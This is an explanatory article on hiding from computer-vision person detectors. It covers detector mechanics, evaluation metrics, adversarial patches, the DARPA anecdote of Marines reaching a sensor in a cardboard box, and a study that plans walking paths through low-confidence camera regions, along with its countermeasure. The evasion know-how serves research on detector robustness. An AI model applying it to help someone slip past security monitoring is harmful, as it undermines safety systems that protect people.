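# Hiding from Computer Vision: Concealment, Adversarial Camouflage and the Limits of Trained Detectors

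## How a camera system detects a person and how it can miss one

Hiding from computer vision means being in view of a camera without its software detecting a person, face or vehicle. Security cameras, cars and drones all use such software. Armies have long used camouflage against human eyes, but software works differently. Engineers train it on example pictures, and it can miss someone any bystander would notice at once. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, classifies deliberate attempts to cause such errors as "evasion", in which the attacker changes the trained model's input but not the model itself.

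Software now often makes the first pass over the footage because people are poor at watching screens for long. Norton, in *A smarter approach to security operations*, cites a study in which 42 professional CCTV operators noticed only about half of the target behaviours during a 90-minute review. Norton works for a company that sells video software, but the difficulty is real enough.

### From image to alarm

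Suppose one fixed camera films one person walking across a yard. The camera sends software a stream of still images, or frames, each a grid of pixels. A detector, which is a trained model, then processes each frame by drawing boxes around objects and labeling them, for example "person".

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) targets YOLOv2, an older detector whose mechanism is easy to follow. YOLOv2 divides the image into a grid of cells, each 32 pixels wide and high, and proposes five boxes per cell. A frame of 640 by 640 pixels yields 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 candidate boxes, nearly all of which contain no object. Each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a class score for every category the detector was trained to recognise. The confidence score is the objectness score multiplied by the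 class score.

The software then discards every box whose confidence score falls below a set threshold. Where several of the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest score, a step called non-maximum suppression. If this works, one box remains around the person in the yard.

Most systems that follow several people or objects through a scene use what *Tetris* (2026) describes as tracking by detection: the detector runs separately on each frame, and a second program, which needs much less computation, links the boxes over time, for instance by how much they overlap from one frame to the next. Other trackers link boxes by motion or appearance, and some, according to *Data collection from highways* (2026), also use low-confidence boxes. For someone trying to hide, this means that a box too weak to count as a detection can still prolong a track that stronger boxes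 began.

Tracking also means that a person has to stay hidden over many frames. At 25 frames a second, a detector that misses the walker in nine frames out of ten still produces two or three boxes every second. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) warn in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that an attack that suppresses a detector in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the person's identity later.

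Whether a few scattered detections raise an alarm depends on the next stage of the system. The framework in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) raises an alarm only when detections are consistent across several frames. This rule is meant to suppress false alarms, which would otherwise make even an accurate detector unusable on continuous video. It also makes an alarm less likely for someone the detector catches only now and then.

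The last stage is a human reviewer, who usually looks only at what the software has passed on. *VESSI* (2026) describes a newer kind of pipeline that uses a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images. The system puts the operator's question to the model for each frame and saves the most confident positive answers for the operator to interpret. In the experiments, the threshold was the tenth-highest confidence among each model's positive answers, so weaker matches never reached the shortlist. Models that describe scenes in words can also put a person in the wrong category. Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* reports that home cameras with such software have tagged people as bears and turkeys. An alert triggered only by the word "person" would miss anyone mislabelled this way.

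### Detection, recognition and tracking

People often use "facial recognition" to describe several different tasks. Person detection determines whether and where a person appears in an image. Face detection does the same for faces, so it can miss someone who looks away from the camera even when a person detector can still detect their body. Face recognition starts with a face that the system has already located. It typically converts the face into a list of numbers, measures the distance between that list and those stored for known people, and accepts a match only if the distance is small enough. Tracking follows the same body from frame to frame under a label such as "person 17", without needing the person's name.

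*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) treats detection, identification, tracking and action recognition as separate targets. The distinction is useful because a rubber mask can defeat face recognition without affecting person detection, and because the failures have different consequences. A missed detection can suppress an alarm, while a corrupted tracker may swap two people's identities or follow somebody who does not exist.

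### What a detector learns

A detector learns to recognize people from labeled photographs, not from a written definition of a person. Annotators draw boxes on many thousands of photographs and label what each box contains. A training program runs the network on these photographs, uses a "loss function" to measure how far the network's output is from the annotators' labels, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference. A typical network has millions of these numbers. Thys and colleagues point out that it is very hard to tell exactly why a network classifies a given picture of a person as a person.

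This procedure rewards any regularity that separates people from non-people in the training photographs, even one that has little to do with being a person. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures arranged the same way. When they moved the shapes to other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Photographs contain similar shortcuts. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network trained on such pictures may fail to recognize a cow at the beach.

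An ordinary test does not reveal this, because its images come from the same collection as the training images and share the same regularities. The failure appears under distribution shift, when the images a model processes in use differ from those it was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues find systematic biases even in very large datasets, so collecting more images helps less than one might hope.

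Recent detectors still have this weakness. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five, including the current YOLO26 and RF-DETR, by pasting unchanged objects from ordinary photographs onto other natural backgrounds. Misses rose by between 90 and 227 per cent, depending on the detector, and false detections fell. The objects were things like vehicles, animals and furniture, so the figures don't measure how often detectors miss people. In unaltered photographs, the detectors also missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least typical settings than in moderately typical ones, so clumsy pasting doesn't fully explain the result.

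On the least fitting backgrounds, the share of objects that received any candidate box in the right place fell by 22.5 per cent, while the average score of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3 per cent. The detectors mostly failed by producing no candidate box for an object rather than by giving it a low score, so lowering the threshold recovers only part of the losses. Better training data helps somewhat. When Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained one detector with about 9 per cent more images, all of them manipulated, its misses fell by 9 to 21 per cent, depending on the manipulation.

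### Measuring hits and misses

To count hits, a tester must decide when a box is in the right place. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the detector's box shares with the annotator's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. A detector's box of the same size, shifted 20 pixels sideways, shares 16,000 of the 24,000 pixels the two boxes cover, so the IoU is 0.67. A box around only the head and shoulders, 100 pixels wide and 80 tall, has an IoU of 0.4. Testers commonly require an IoU above 0.5, so the head-and-shoulders box would count as a miss.

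Recall is the share of people present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct. Both depend on the threshold. Suppose a frame contains five people. The detector places well-fitting boxes on four of them, with scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.47 and 0.31, and no box on the fifth. It also places boxes on a statue, with a score of 0.44, and a shadow, with a score of 0.22.

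| Threshold | People found | False detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 3 of 5 | 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 67% | 80% |

The detector misses the fifth person at every threshold. There is no standard threshold: Thys and colleagues used 0.4, while Zlotnikov and colleagues used 0.25. Thys and colleagues interpreted recall as the share of alarms that still go off.

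Average precision (AP) summarises accuracy over all thresholds. To calculate it, one goes down the list of boxes from the highest score, notes the precision each time a new person appears, and adds up these values, each weighted by the gain in recall. Here that gives 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) = 0.76. If the person with the score of 0.81 puts on a shirt that lowers it to 0.35, the detector no longer reports that person at a threshold of 0.4. Recall drops from 60 to 40 per cent, but AP falls only from 0.76 to 0.71. A modest fall in AP can therefore occur even when the shirt completely hides one person at the threshold in use.

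Average precision (AP) can also exaggerate how well an attack works. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which a printed pattern makes the detector replace one good box with several poor ones, or shrink the box to the upper body. AP falls to nearly zero, although the detector still marks every person and a car would still brake. Attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images in which the attack works, exaggerates in the same way if a badly fitting box counts as a miss. Cao and colleagues propose a stricter test, which counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them.

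ASR also needs to be compared with the detector's ordinary miss rate. If a detector misses the wearer of a patterned shirt in 70 of 100 photographs, the ASR is 70 per cent, but it might have missed the same person in a plain shirt in 20. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, subtract those ordinary failures and call the remainder, here 50 points, the attack gain. They also object to quoting a single rate for all conditions. To test an image classifier, they attached printed patterns to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographed the objects from many positions. Within one metre, the attack succeeded in 63 per cent of photographs taken nearly head-on and in 0.2 per cent of those taken from more than 45 degrees to the side.

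### Three ways to escape detection

The simplest way to hide from a detector is to block the camera's view with a wall, a crowd or a sheet, since the detector can only use the pixels it receives. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) lists results on a standard set of street scenes for detectors published between 2018 and 2022. The average miss rate was between about 9 and 11 per cent when at least 65 per cent of the pedestrian was in view, and between 33 and 53 per cent when less was. Covering oneself takes no knowledge of the model, but it does nothing against older software that flags anything that moves without identifying it. That software also flags swaying branches and passing animals, which is one reason operators turned to trained detectors.

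A person can also evade detection in plain view by looking unlike the training images, through an odd posture, outline or setting. When Zlotnikov and colleagues rotated objects within their photographs, misses rose by 94 per cent on average; when they shrank them, misses rose by 106 per cent. In an image, a person lying down is something like a standing person rotated. The official French evaluation of algorithmic video surveillance, hosted by Vie publique, rated performance broadly satisfactory for intrusion and crowd density but very unsatisfactory for a person on the ground after a fall. Unfamiliar posture is a plausible reason, though perhaps not the only one. This approach requires a fair guess at what the training images contained, but no access to the model. The Marines who approached a military sensor under a cardboard box combined both methods, since the box hid their bodies and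 was itself an unusual moving object.

The remaining way to avoid detection is to carry an adversarial pattern, which is a pattern optimised to make a model err. A program repeatedly changes the pattern's pixels in whichever direction lowers the detector's score for "person". This requires knowledge of some model to optimise against. An adversarial pattern confined to a small area is called a patch.

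In a white-box attack, the designer of the pattern has access to the target model's internals, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the designer can at most submit images and see the outputs. NIST notes that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Few people who want to cross a yard unseen can query the system that guards it at all. They can instead compute a pattern against a detector they can download and hope that it also works on the system they face. A pattern's success against a model it was not made for is called transfer.

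Many patterns fail against detectors other than the ones they were designed to fool. Thys and colleagues reported that their patches did not work well against a detector with a completely different architecture. Cao and colleagues did better in 2025 with patterns computed on a single detector. By their strict measure, other detectors missed at least one pedestrian entirely in up to 52 per cent of images. However, the patterns were overlaid on existing images, so they were not tested against the effects of printing, folds or bad light.

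Attackers outside the laboratory may not bother with the computation. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising anything.

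## The Marines who reached a DARPA sensor undetected

Some years before 2023, eight United States Marines approached a robot with a person-detection system, and the system detected none of them. They used no computed patterns. The story comes from Phil Root, an Army officer who managed programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. Root told it to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, who published it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023).

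### The exercise as Root told it

The fullest press account is Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. In it, Scharre explains that DARPA wanted a system that could identify people in complex urban surroundings and detect anyone approaching a squad. People are hard for such a system to identify. Root told Scharre that a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, but a person looks different when standing, walking or carrying a weapon. To provide training data, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor.

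On the seventh day, Root reversed the roles. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, and any Marine who got close enough to touch it undetected would win (Time Extension, 2023).

Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others shared a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". Another stripped a fir tree and walked like one, with only his smile visible, according to the passages of the book that Futurism quotes. Root said that none of the eight Marines was detected, and Time Extension and Kotaku Australia add that all eight reached the robot. These methods cover five of the Marines, and none of the press accounts describes how the other three approached.

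The accounts differ on other details, probably because most of their writers worked from a few excerpts that Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, posted on Twitter on 18 January 2023, almost six weeks before the book came out. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) describes the Army testing security cameras, while Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) describes a robot. Root's words were "touch this robot", so the cameras were presumably mounted on it. All the accounts agree that the people trying to evade it were Marines. The Army may have been mentioned because of Root's rank, or because the program served both Army and Marine infantry squads.

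Kotaku Australia reports cartwheels instead of somersaults and adds running to its description of the training data. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* describes the system as motion detection. That is very unlikely to be right, because software that flags anything that moves would have flagged a Marine rolling across a traffic circle. Business Insider says the Marines invented the contest, but Root's remark that he "wanted to see, game on, what would happen" suggests that the idea was his.

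### When it happened

None of the accounts gives a year. The best clue comes from a DARPA spokesperson, who told Business Insider that the story appeared to refer to an early prototype test in a program called Squad X Core Technologies. DARPA (2015) announced the program's first contracts in December 2015, when Major Christopher Orlowski was managing it. Root had taken over by November 2018, according to DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018). He became deputy director of another office in June 2019, according to DARPA's *Dr. Phil Root*.

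Root's words suggest that he was running the program when he set the challenge. If so, the exercise took place between December 2015 and about mid-2019, more likely towards the end of that period. Task & Purpose gives Root the title of his later post, which he held until February 2022, so he had probably changed jobs by the time he described the exercise to Scharre.

Of the four aims that DARPA's *SXCT* lists for the Core Technologies program, the one that matches the exercise is "squad sensing", which meant detecting possible threats at the pace of soldiers on foot, using data from several sources. A related program, Squad X Experimentation, built complete prototypes, partly from technologies that Core Technologies had identified. Its first test was in August 2018 at Twentynine Palms, California, according to C4ISRNET. DARPA reported that robots in that test located enemy positions so that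 Marines could fire a 40mm grenade before the enemy noticed them.

DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes further tests at Twentynine Palms in early 2019. Squads moved between open desert and mock city blocks while ground and air robots scouted ahead and watched their flanks with radar, cameras and electronic surveillance tools, some of them simulated. The article does not mention a cardboard box. The exercise in which Marines reached the sensor undetected probably took place somewhere else, since fir trees are hard to find in that desert.

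The accounts also don't specify which detector the robot ran. Kitware, a software company with a Core Technologies contract, describes a system of the general type, but nothing connects it to this robot. Kitware's system used deep learning to improve person detection with inexpensive cameras on drones, ground robots and squad members. The company lists poor resolution, shadows and partly hidden targets among the main difficulties.

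### Somersaults, a box and a fir tree

The somersaulting Marines stayed in full view and changed only their pose. A rolling person makes a shape about as wide as it is high, with the head tucked in and the legs uppermost for part of each turn, while a walking person is tall and narrow with the head at the top. Six days of walking would have given a detector few examples of the rolling shape. In tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, rotation alone sharply raised the number of objects missed, and a somersault also folds the body.

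Most of the 300 metres was probably easy to cross undetected. If a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees, a standing person 300 metres away is about 10 pixels tall and a rolling one about 5, so a detector might well miss both. At 30 metres they are about 100 and 50 pixels tall, and a walking Marine should be easy to find. If each roll covers two metres and takes three seconds, the last 30 metres take 45 seconds, or 1,125 frames at 25 frames a second, and a detector that misses someone in all of them has a systematic weakness.

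The detector may also have found the rolling Marines now and then, since a person comes close to a crouch or an upright position once in every roll. If the system raised an alarm only after consistent detections over several frames, it would have discarded a brief detection as noise.

The cardboard box hid two Marines completely or almost completely. If it reached the ground, the camera recorded only cardboard, and a detector that found no person in the image was correct. Tracking could not help, because there were no detections to link. A bystander would notice the box moving and hear laughter from inside it, but neither clue appears in a single still frame.

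The fir tree hid most of the Marine's body and gave him an outline that a person detector learns to treat as background. Feifel and colleagues list much higher miss rates for people who are even partly covered. But the Marine stayed upright and part of his face was visible, so the image contained some evidence of a person, which the image of the box may not have.

HotHardware interprets the tricks as a twist on ordinary camouflage, which breaks up the outline of the body so that it blends in. This explanation fits the fir tree disguise better than the somersaults, because the rolling Marines changed their outline without blending into anything, and any human sentry would have noticed them.

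### Brittleness, or nothing to find

Scharre attributes the success of all the tricks to distribution shift. The system had learned to detect people walking, he writes, so it missed people who rolled or wore disguises, although a human would easily have seen through the tricks. He calls such algorithms brittle, meaning that they can work well in familiar conditions and break down in unfamiliar ones. He told Task & Purpose that there will always be edge cases, however much engineers improve the algorithms.

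Scharre argues that this is a particular problem for armed forces, because their opponents adapt. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of people who walk and nobody who somersaults. If one person in 10,000 somersaults, the detector's overall recall is still 94.99 per cent, and an ordinary test would not reveal the gap. If opponents discover the gap and all somersault, recall falls to zero. Average recall on typical cases, which is a reasonable guide for a shop counting its customers, is therefore a poor guide for a sentry.

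Scharre also calls the problem "mistaking performance for competence", a phrase the roboticist Brooks (2015) had used earlier in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. According to Task & Purpose, Scharre is describing a human tendency, although PetaPixel attributes the mistake to the AI. People see a system do one task well and assume it has the wider abilities a human would need to do that task equally well. Any sentry who can spot a man walking across a square can also spot one rolling across it, so an observer easily assumes the same of a machine.

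Time Extension has a simpler explanation, that nobody had programmed the algorithm to treat a cardboard box, moving or not, as human. "Programmed" is a loose word for a system that learns from images, but the point is fair. A person detector has nothing to find when something covers the person, so missing someone under a box doesn't show that the detector is brittle.

Considering what more training would do can help us choose between these explanations. Photographs of people rolling, crawling and crouching would probably help a detector find the somersaulting Marines, because their bodies are visible in the images. Engineers could also add photographs of boxes with Marines inside and label them "person". But an empty box can look identical to one with a Marine inside, so a detector trained on these labels would also report people in empty boxes.

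Scharre's explanation therefore fits the somersaults well, but the box is better explained by the fact that no part of a person was visible to detect. The fir tree falls in between, because training on partly hidden people helps only to the extent that the person still shows.

Scharre's warning about performance and competence applies even to the box. The squad needed to know whether anyone was approaching, but the detector could only detect whether a visible person appeared in the image. That difference did not matter during the six days of walking.

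### How much the result proves

The story rests entirely on Root's recollection, as he told it to Scharre. The press accounts repeat it without adding any data, such as the confidence threshold, the camera resolution or what the detector reported in each frame. The story is more credible because it reflects badly on Root's own program, and because DARPA's spokesperson, who had not read the book, appeared to recognise the experiment and did not dispute the result.

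The most serious omission from the accounts is how often, and at what distance, the robot detected Marines who simply walked up to it. If it regularly missed them too, the disguises deserve less credit. This is a real possibility, because DARPA called the robot an early prototype.

Eight successes in eight attempts also leave the underlying success rate uncertain. Suppose that the attempts are independent and each has the same probability p of evading the system. The probability that all eight succeed is then p⁸. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on p is the value at which p⁸ equals 0.05, which is about 0.69. The result is therefore compatible with a system that catches almost a third of such attempts.

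The attempts were not independent. The two Marines in the box could only succeed or fail together, and the two who somersaulted relied on the same weakness. Counting each pair as one attempt leaves six attempts and lowers the lower bound on the success rate to 61 per cent. If the three Marines whose methods are unknown also went as a group, there were only four attempts and the bound is 47 per cent. The box was tried only once, which at this level of confidence rules out only success rates below 5 per cent.

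The Marines also had an advantage that most intruders lack, because they had just spent six days with the robot. Staff Sergeant Andrew Hall, who advised on the later Squad X tests, told DARPA that such experiments let Marines see what the technology can do and, "more specifically, what it can't do". However, Futurism reports that the same eight Marines had supplied the training data. The detector could therefore have learned what these particular men looked like, at least when they walked.

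A funny failure also spreads more easily than a success. The spokesperson told Business Insider that the team's detection ability exceeded expectations in the next experiment, which had a far more challenging environment, but the other outlets leave this out. The spokesperson gave no figures, so the later success is as hard to check as the earlier failure.

### Newer systems and a moving box

Scharre told Task & Purpose that AI was advancing rapidly and that the test did not show what AI could do in 2023. Progress since then has been fast, but it has not necessarily helped equally against every trick. The current detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested still have trouble with visible objects in unusual positions. A better person detector helps little against the box, because the picture still contains no visible person. Catching it requires software that also reports things other than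 people.

Later Squad X robots had some of this ability. In *Knock, knock. Who's there?*, Stone describes a 2019 system that combined infrared scans, motion data and still images. Root said the robot showed its operator the motion it had detected, a picture and any weapon, and how these together indicated a threat. Root's team also trained the system to prioritize doors and windows so that it could find people as soon as they came out. That makes sense on a street but helps less against people who approach across open ground.

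Whether such a robot would report the box depends on how its software combines the evidence. If motion counts only where the detector also finds a person, the robot ignores the box. If motion alone is enough, the robot reports the box, along with everything else that moves. False alarms are a serious problem for a squad that may respond with a grenade, although Root told DARPA that a human would be involved in any lethal action. A compromise would be to send the operator a picture of anything large that keeps coming closer, because most Marines would be suspicious of a cardboard box that had crossed 200 metres of open ground.

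Adding an infrared sensor would help less than one might expect, because cardboard blocks the heat radiated by the people under it, at least until the cardboard warms up.

Anomaly detection software learns what footage from a particular place normally looks like and flags departures from it, so nobody has to list the possible disguises in advance. It should flag a box crossing a traffic circle, provided that it takes account of movement as well as appearance, because a cardboard box lying in a street is an ordinary sight, as is a fir tree where firs grow. It also flags harmless novelties, such as a delivery cart on a new route.

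Vision-language models can recognise a box as a box, so they do not depend on finding a person. Whether such a model would flag the box depends largely on the question it is asked and the input it receives. The VESSI system gives its model one frame at a time. If the question is whether a person is visible, the correct answer for the box is no. If the question is whether anything looks unusual, one frame of a box on a road gives little reason to say yes. A model that receives several frames in order could compare the box's positions and report that it was coming closer, without needing earlier examples of Marines in boxes. A microphone would also have helped to detect the Marines.

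## People missed by street cameras without any disguise

The story of the Marines doesn't include how often the robot missed people who walked up to it without a disguise. Researchers have measured how often other detectors miss such people, and Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025) tried to exploit these misses. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, they asked whether a pedestrian in ordinary clothes could avoid detection just by choosing where to walk.

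The method assumes distribution shift, since a street camera films people at whatever distance, angle and light the street provides. If the detector is weaker in some parts of the picture, a person who walks through those parts should be harder to detect. The method needs no printed pattern or access to the detector's internals, but it needs footage from the camera and knowledge of which detector the operator runs.

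Shams and colleagues present the method as protection for pedestrians whose images are streamed online without their consent. *Securing CCTV Cameras Against Blind Spots* (2024), the abstract of their earlier talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, presents the same idea as an attack by a "malicious actor".

### Confidence at 72 positions

The team began with one person standing still in front of a camera. They filmed for one minute at each of 72 combinations of distance (2.5, 5 and 10 metres), body angle (eight) and camera height (three, between 0.6 and 2.4 metres). They did this in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and in a laboratory. They then ran five detectors on the footage (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, SSD, DiffusionDet and RTMDet) and averaged the confidence scores of the "person" boxes in each recording.

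YOLOv3, an older detector, varied a great deal. These are its average scores in the laboratory with the camera at 1.8 metres:

| Distance | Square to the camera | Side-on |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 5 m | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 10 m | 0.87 | 0.42 |

At the same camera height in morning sunlight, the side-on score at 10 metres was zero, so YOLOv3 presumably drew no "person" box in the whole minute.

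The effect of light varied by detector. YOLOv3 gave the person standing square to the camera at 10 metres an average score of 0.65 in the afternoon and 0.94 at night. Faster R-CNN, by contrast, scored at least 0.99 at every position in daylight but as low as 0.55 at night.

A detector's average confidence score is only a rough guide to how often it misses someone, because the average excludes frames where the detector draws no box. Suppose one detector finds a person in 10 of 100 frames, with a score of 0.9 each time, and another finds the same person in all 100 frames with a score of 0.6. The first has the higher average but is much easier to evade.

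### From a heatmap to a path

For the street scenes, Shams and colleagues used 17 public recordings of about four hours each from Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco. They ran each detector on one frame every two seconds, or about 7,200 frames per recording. They then made a heatmap of the detector's confidence across the scene by averaging, for each pixel, the confidence of all the "person" boxes that covered it. At Shibuya Crossing, confidence was low far from the camera and close to it, where a pole partly hid people walking past.

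A program then searches the heatmap for a path between two points. It treats each pixel as a node linked to its eight neighbours and uses a modified version of Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network. The modified version minimises the highest confidence value on the path rather than the sum of the values along it.

Suppose one route crosses three pixels with values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and another crosses four pixels with values of 0.7 each. The ordinary algorithm chooses the shorter route because its total is 1.9 instead of 2.8. The modified algorithm chooses the longer one because its maximum is 0.7 instead of 0.9. The longer route is a sensible choice if a single strong detection is enough to raise an alarm.

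The program ignores pixels where the detector never found anyone. This keeps the path off walls and out of the sky, but it also excludes any place where the detector missed everyone who walked there, which would be the best place to hide.

### A modest reduction

The team compared the chosen paths with direct and random ones, using 100 pairs of start and end points in each recording. With Faster R-CNN, the highest confidence on a path averaged 0.71 for the chosen paths and 0.80 for both of the others. The average confidence was 0.52 on the chosen paths, 0.59 on direct paths and 0.65 on random ones. The study's abstract reports the reduction of 0.13 against random paths, but the reduction of 0.07 against direct paths is more useful because most people walk fairly directly.

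For the other four detectors, the chosen path lowered the maximum by 0.06 to 0.09 compared with the direct path. For YOLOv3 at Shibuya Crossing, the detailed results from 2025 show reductions of about 0.06 in the maximum and 0.08 in the average, smaller than the 0.10 and 0.16 in the earlier DEF CON abstract.

Reductions of this size matter only if the operator's threshold falls between the scores for the direct path and the chosen path. At a threshold of 0.5, Faster R-CNN would probably still detect someone on the chosen path, since even in the most favourable recording the maximum averaged 0.59. With RTMDet, the average maximum fell from 0.45 on the direct path to 0.39 on the chosen one. That could prevent detection at a threshold of 0.4, but at 0.5 the typical score is too low for detection even on the direct path. Individual scores vary around these averages, so a walker would sometimes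 do better and sometimes worse.

Nobody walked the paths. Shams and colleagues scored them on the same heatmaps the program had used to choose them, so the chosen path was bound to have the lowest maximum, and the experiment could only measure how much lower it was. Some of the weak spots may also have been weak by chance. Scoring each path on a second recording of the same street would have been a fairer test. A real walker also covers many pixels at once, but the program scores a path along a single line of pixels.

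### A threshold that depends on location

Shams and colleagues also propose a countermeasure called the Location-Based Adaptive Threshold (L-BAT). It divides the confidence score of each new box by the average heatmap value of the pixels inside the box, and caps the result at 1. A score of 0.45 rises to 0.9 where the average is 0.5, but only to 0.5 where the average is 0.9. Scores never fall, so this has the same effect as lowering the threshold everywhere, and most where the detector is weakest.

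The table gives the average maximum confidence on direct paths and on paths chosen to avoid detection, with and without the countermeasure.

| Detector | Direct | Chosen | Direct, with L-BAT | Chosen, with L-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| DiffusionDet | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| SSD | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
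| RTMDet | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Shams and colleagues write that the countermeasure, L-BAT, shrinks the chosen path's advantage in maximum confidence from 0.09 to zero for Faster R-CNN, but they compare the chosen path with L-BAT to the direct path without it. When both paths have L-BAT, the chosen path keeps an advantage of 0.06. For YOLOv3, the advantage grows slightly, from 0.08 to 0.10.

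L-BAT recovers some of the missed people. With it, Faster R-CNN found 96 per cent of a sample of pedestrians, up from 93, while its false positive rate rose from 19 to 22 per cent. SSD improved far more, from 18 to 72 per cent, and its false positive rate rose from 5 to 19 per cent. The study compares L-BAT only with the unaltered detectors, so it is unclear how much of the improvement an operator could get by lowering the threshold everywhere.

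These rates are also not recall in the usual sense, because SSD, rather than a human, picked the pedestrians in the sample. It presumably did so at a lower threshold than in the test, but the sample still leaves out anyone SSD could not find at all. Some of the "false" detections may also have been real people whom SSD had missed.

Each heatmap applies to one camera view, one kind of lighting and one detector. Shams and colleagues list this as a limitation of the countermeasure, and it limits the walker just as much.

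### Why position, posture and light matter

A person far from the camera occupies fewer pixels, which gives the detector less detail. A person seen from the side has a narrower outline, with one arm and often one leg hidden behind the other. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) measured such effects on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in 31 European cities. At a threshold of 0.25, eight detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the camera, and 6.3 points more often than people with their backs to it. The differences remained among people more than 110 pixels tall, so size in the picture does not explain them.

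Hidden legs raise the miss rate much more than a hidden face does. The rate rose by about 21 points on average when a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight, and by about 5 when an eye, ear or the nose was. Parked cars and low walls hide the legs, which the detectors seem to depend on most. Some of the difference between legs and face may come from the scoring, which can count a box around only the upper body as a miss.

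Training data contributes to these weaknesses. According to *HitoMi-Cam* (2025), about 85 per cent of the people in COCO, a collection of photographs widely used to train detectors, are upright. In *TriSAR-3D and PaintFusion*, Kramer, Wachenfeld and von Stryk (2026) removed people lying down from the training data, and average precision for that pose fell to nearly zero in every detector they tested. Their detectors use laser scans, in some cases combined with camera images, so the size of the effect may differ for ordinary cameras.

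Engineers can also filter out rare postures when they prepare the data. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula, 2026) examined an automatic filter that discards pictures in which software cannot reliably locate a person's joints. By four measures, pictures of workers kneeling, squatting or bending over passed about a quarter to two-thirds as often as pictures of other workers.

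In a separate test with simulated construction sites, recall fell by about 17 points when Agarwal and colleagues changed standing figures to poses taken from real workers, partly because the new poses made the figures shorter in the picture. Among 130 figures that were clear of the others, recall fell by 29 points, and it still fell by 18 when the researchers shrank the standing figures to the same height. The choice of human models also affected recall, which rose by 17 points when the researchers replaced the original models with new ones, all of them standing.

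Rarity does not explain every weakness. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found three times as many people with straight arms as with bent ones, yet the detectors' miss rate was 4.9 percentage points higher for people with straight arms. A bent elbow may make a person's outline more distinctive.

Where the training pictures come from also matters. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures of German roads and tested it on 350 street scenes from Lagos. Its average precision fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The same type of detector trained on another collection, CityPersons, reached 0.74 on the Lagos scenes. The two collections differ in size, cameras and labelling as well as location, so geography may not be the main cause.

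Darkness can make a detector miss everyone. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors for finding people from the air in search and rescue. Every model's recall was above 0.74 in clear conditions and fell to zero after an exposure loss of 4.5 stops, which leaves about one twenty-third of the light.

Clothing can make a person easier or harder to detect, depending on the system. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026), a motionless person in earth tones was rarely among the 16 strongest detections from a drone at 60 metres or higher, while the same person in a bright vest often was. But *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from the American road safety institute IIHS, warns that clothing meant to make pedestrians stand out to drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. In the institute's tests, two of three car models repeatedly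 struck the dummy, according to Safety+Health's *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi vis clothing, IIHS says*.

### Ordinary misses as a baseline

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on pedestrians who were not trying to hide. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22 per cent of them on average, with a range from 6 to 42 per cent. YOLOv12-X, one of the newer detectors, missed 19 per cent at that threshold, 27 per cent at 0.5 and 51 per cent at 0.75.

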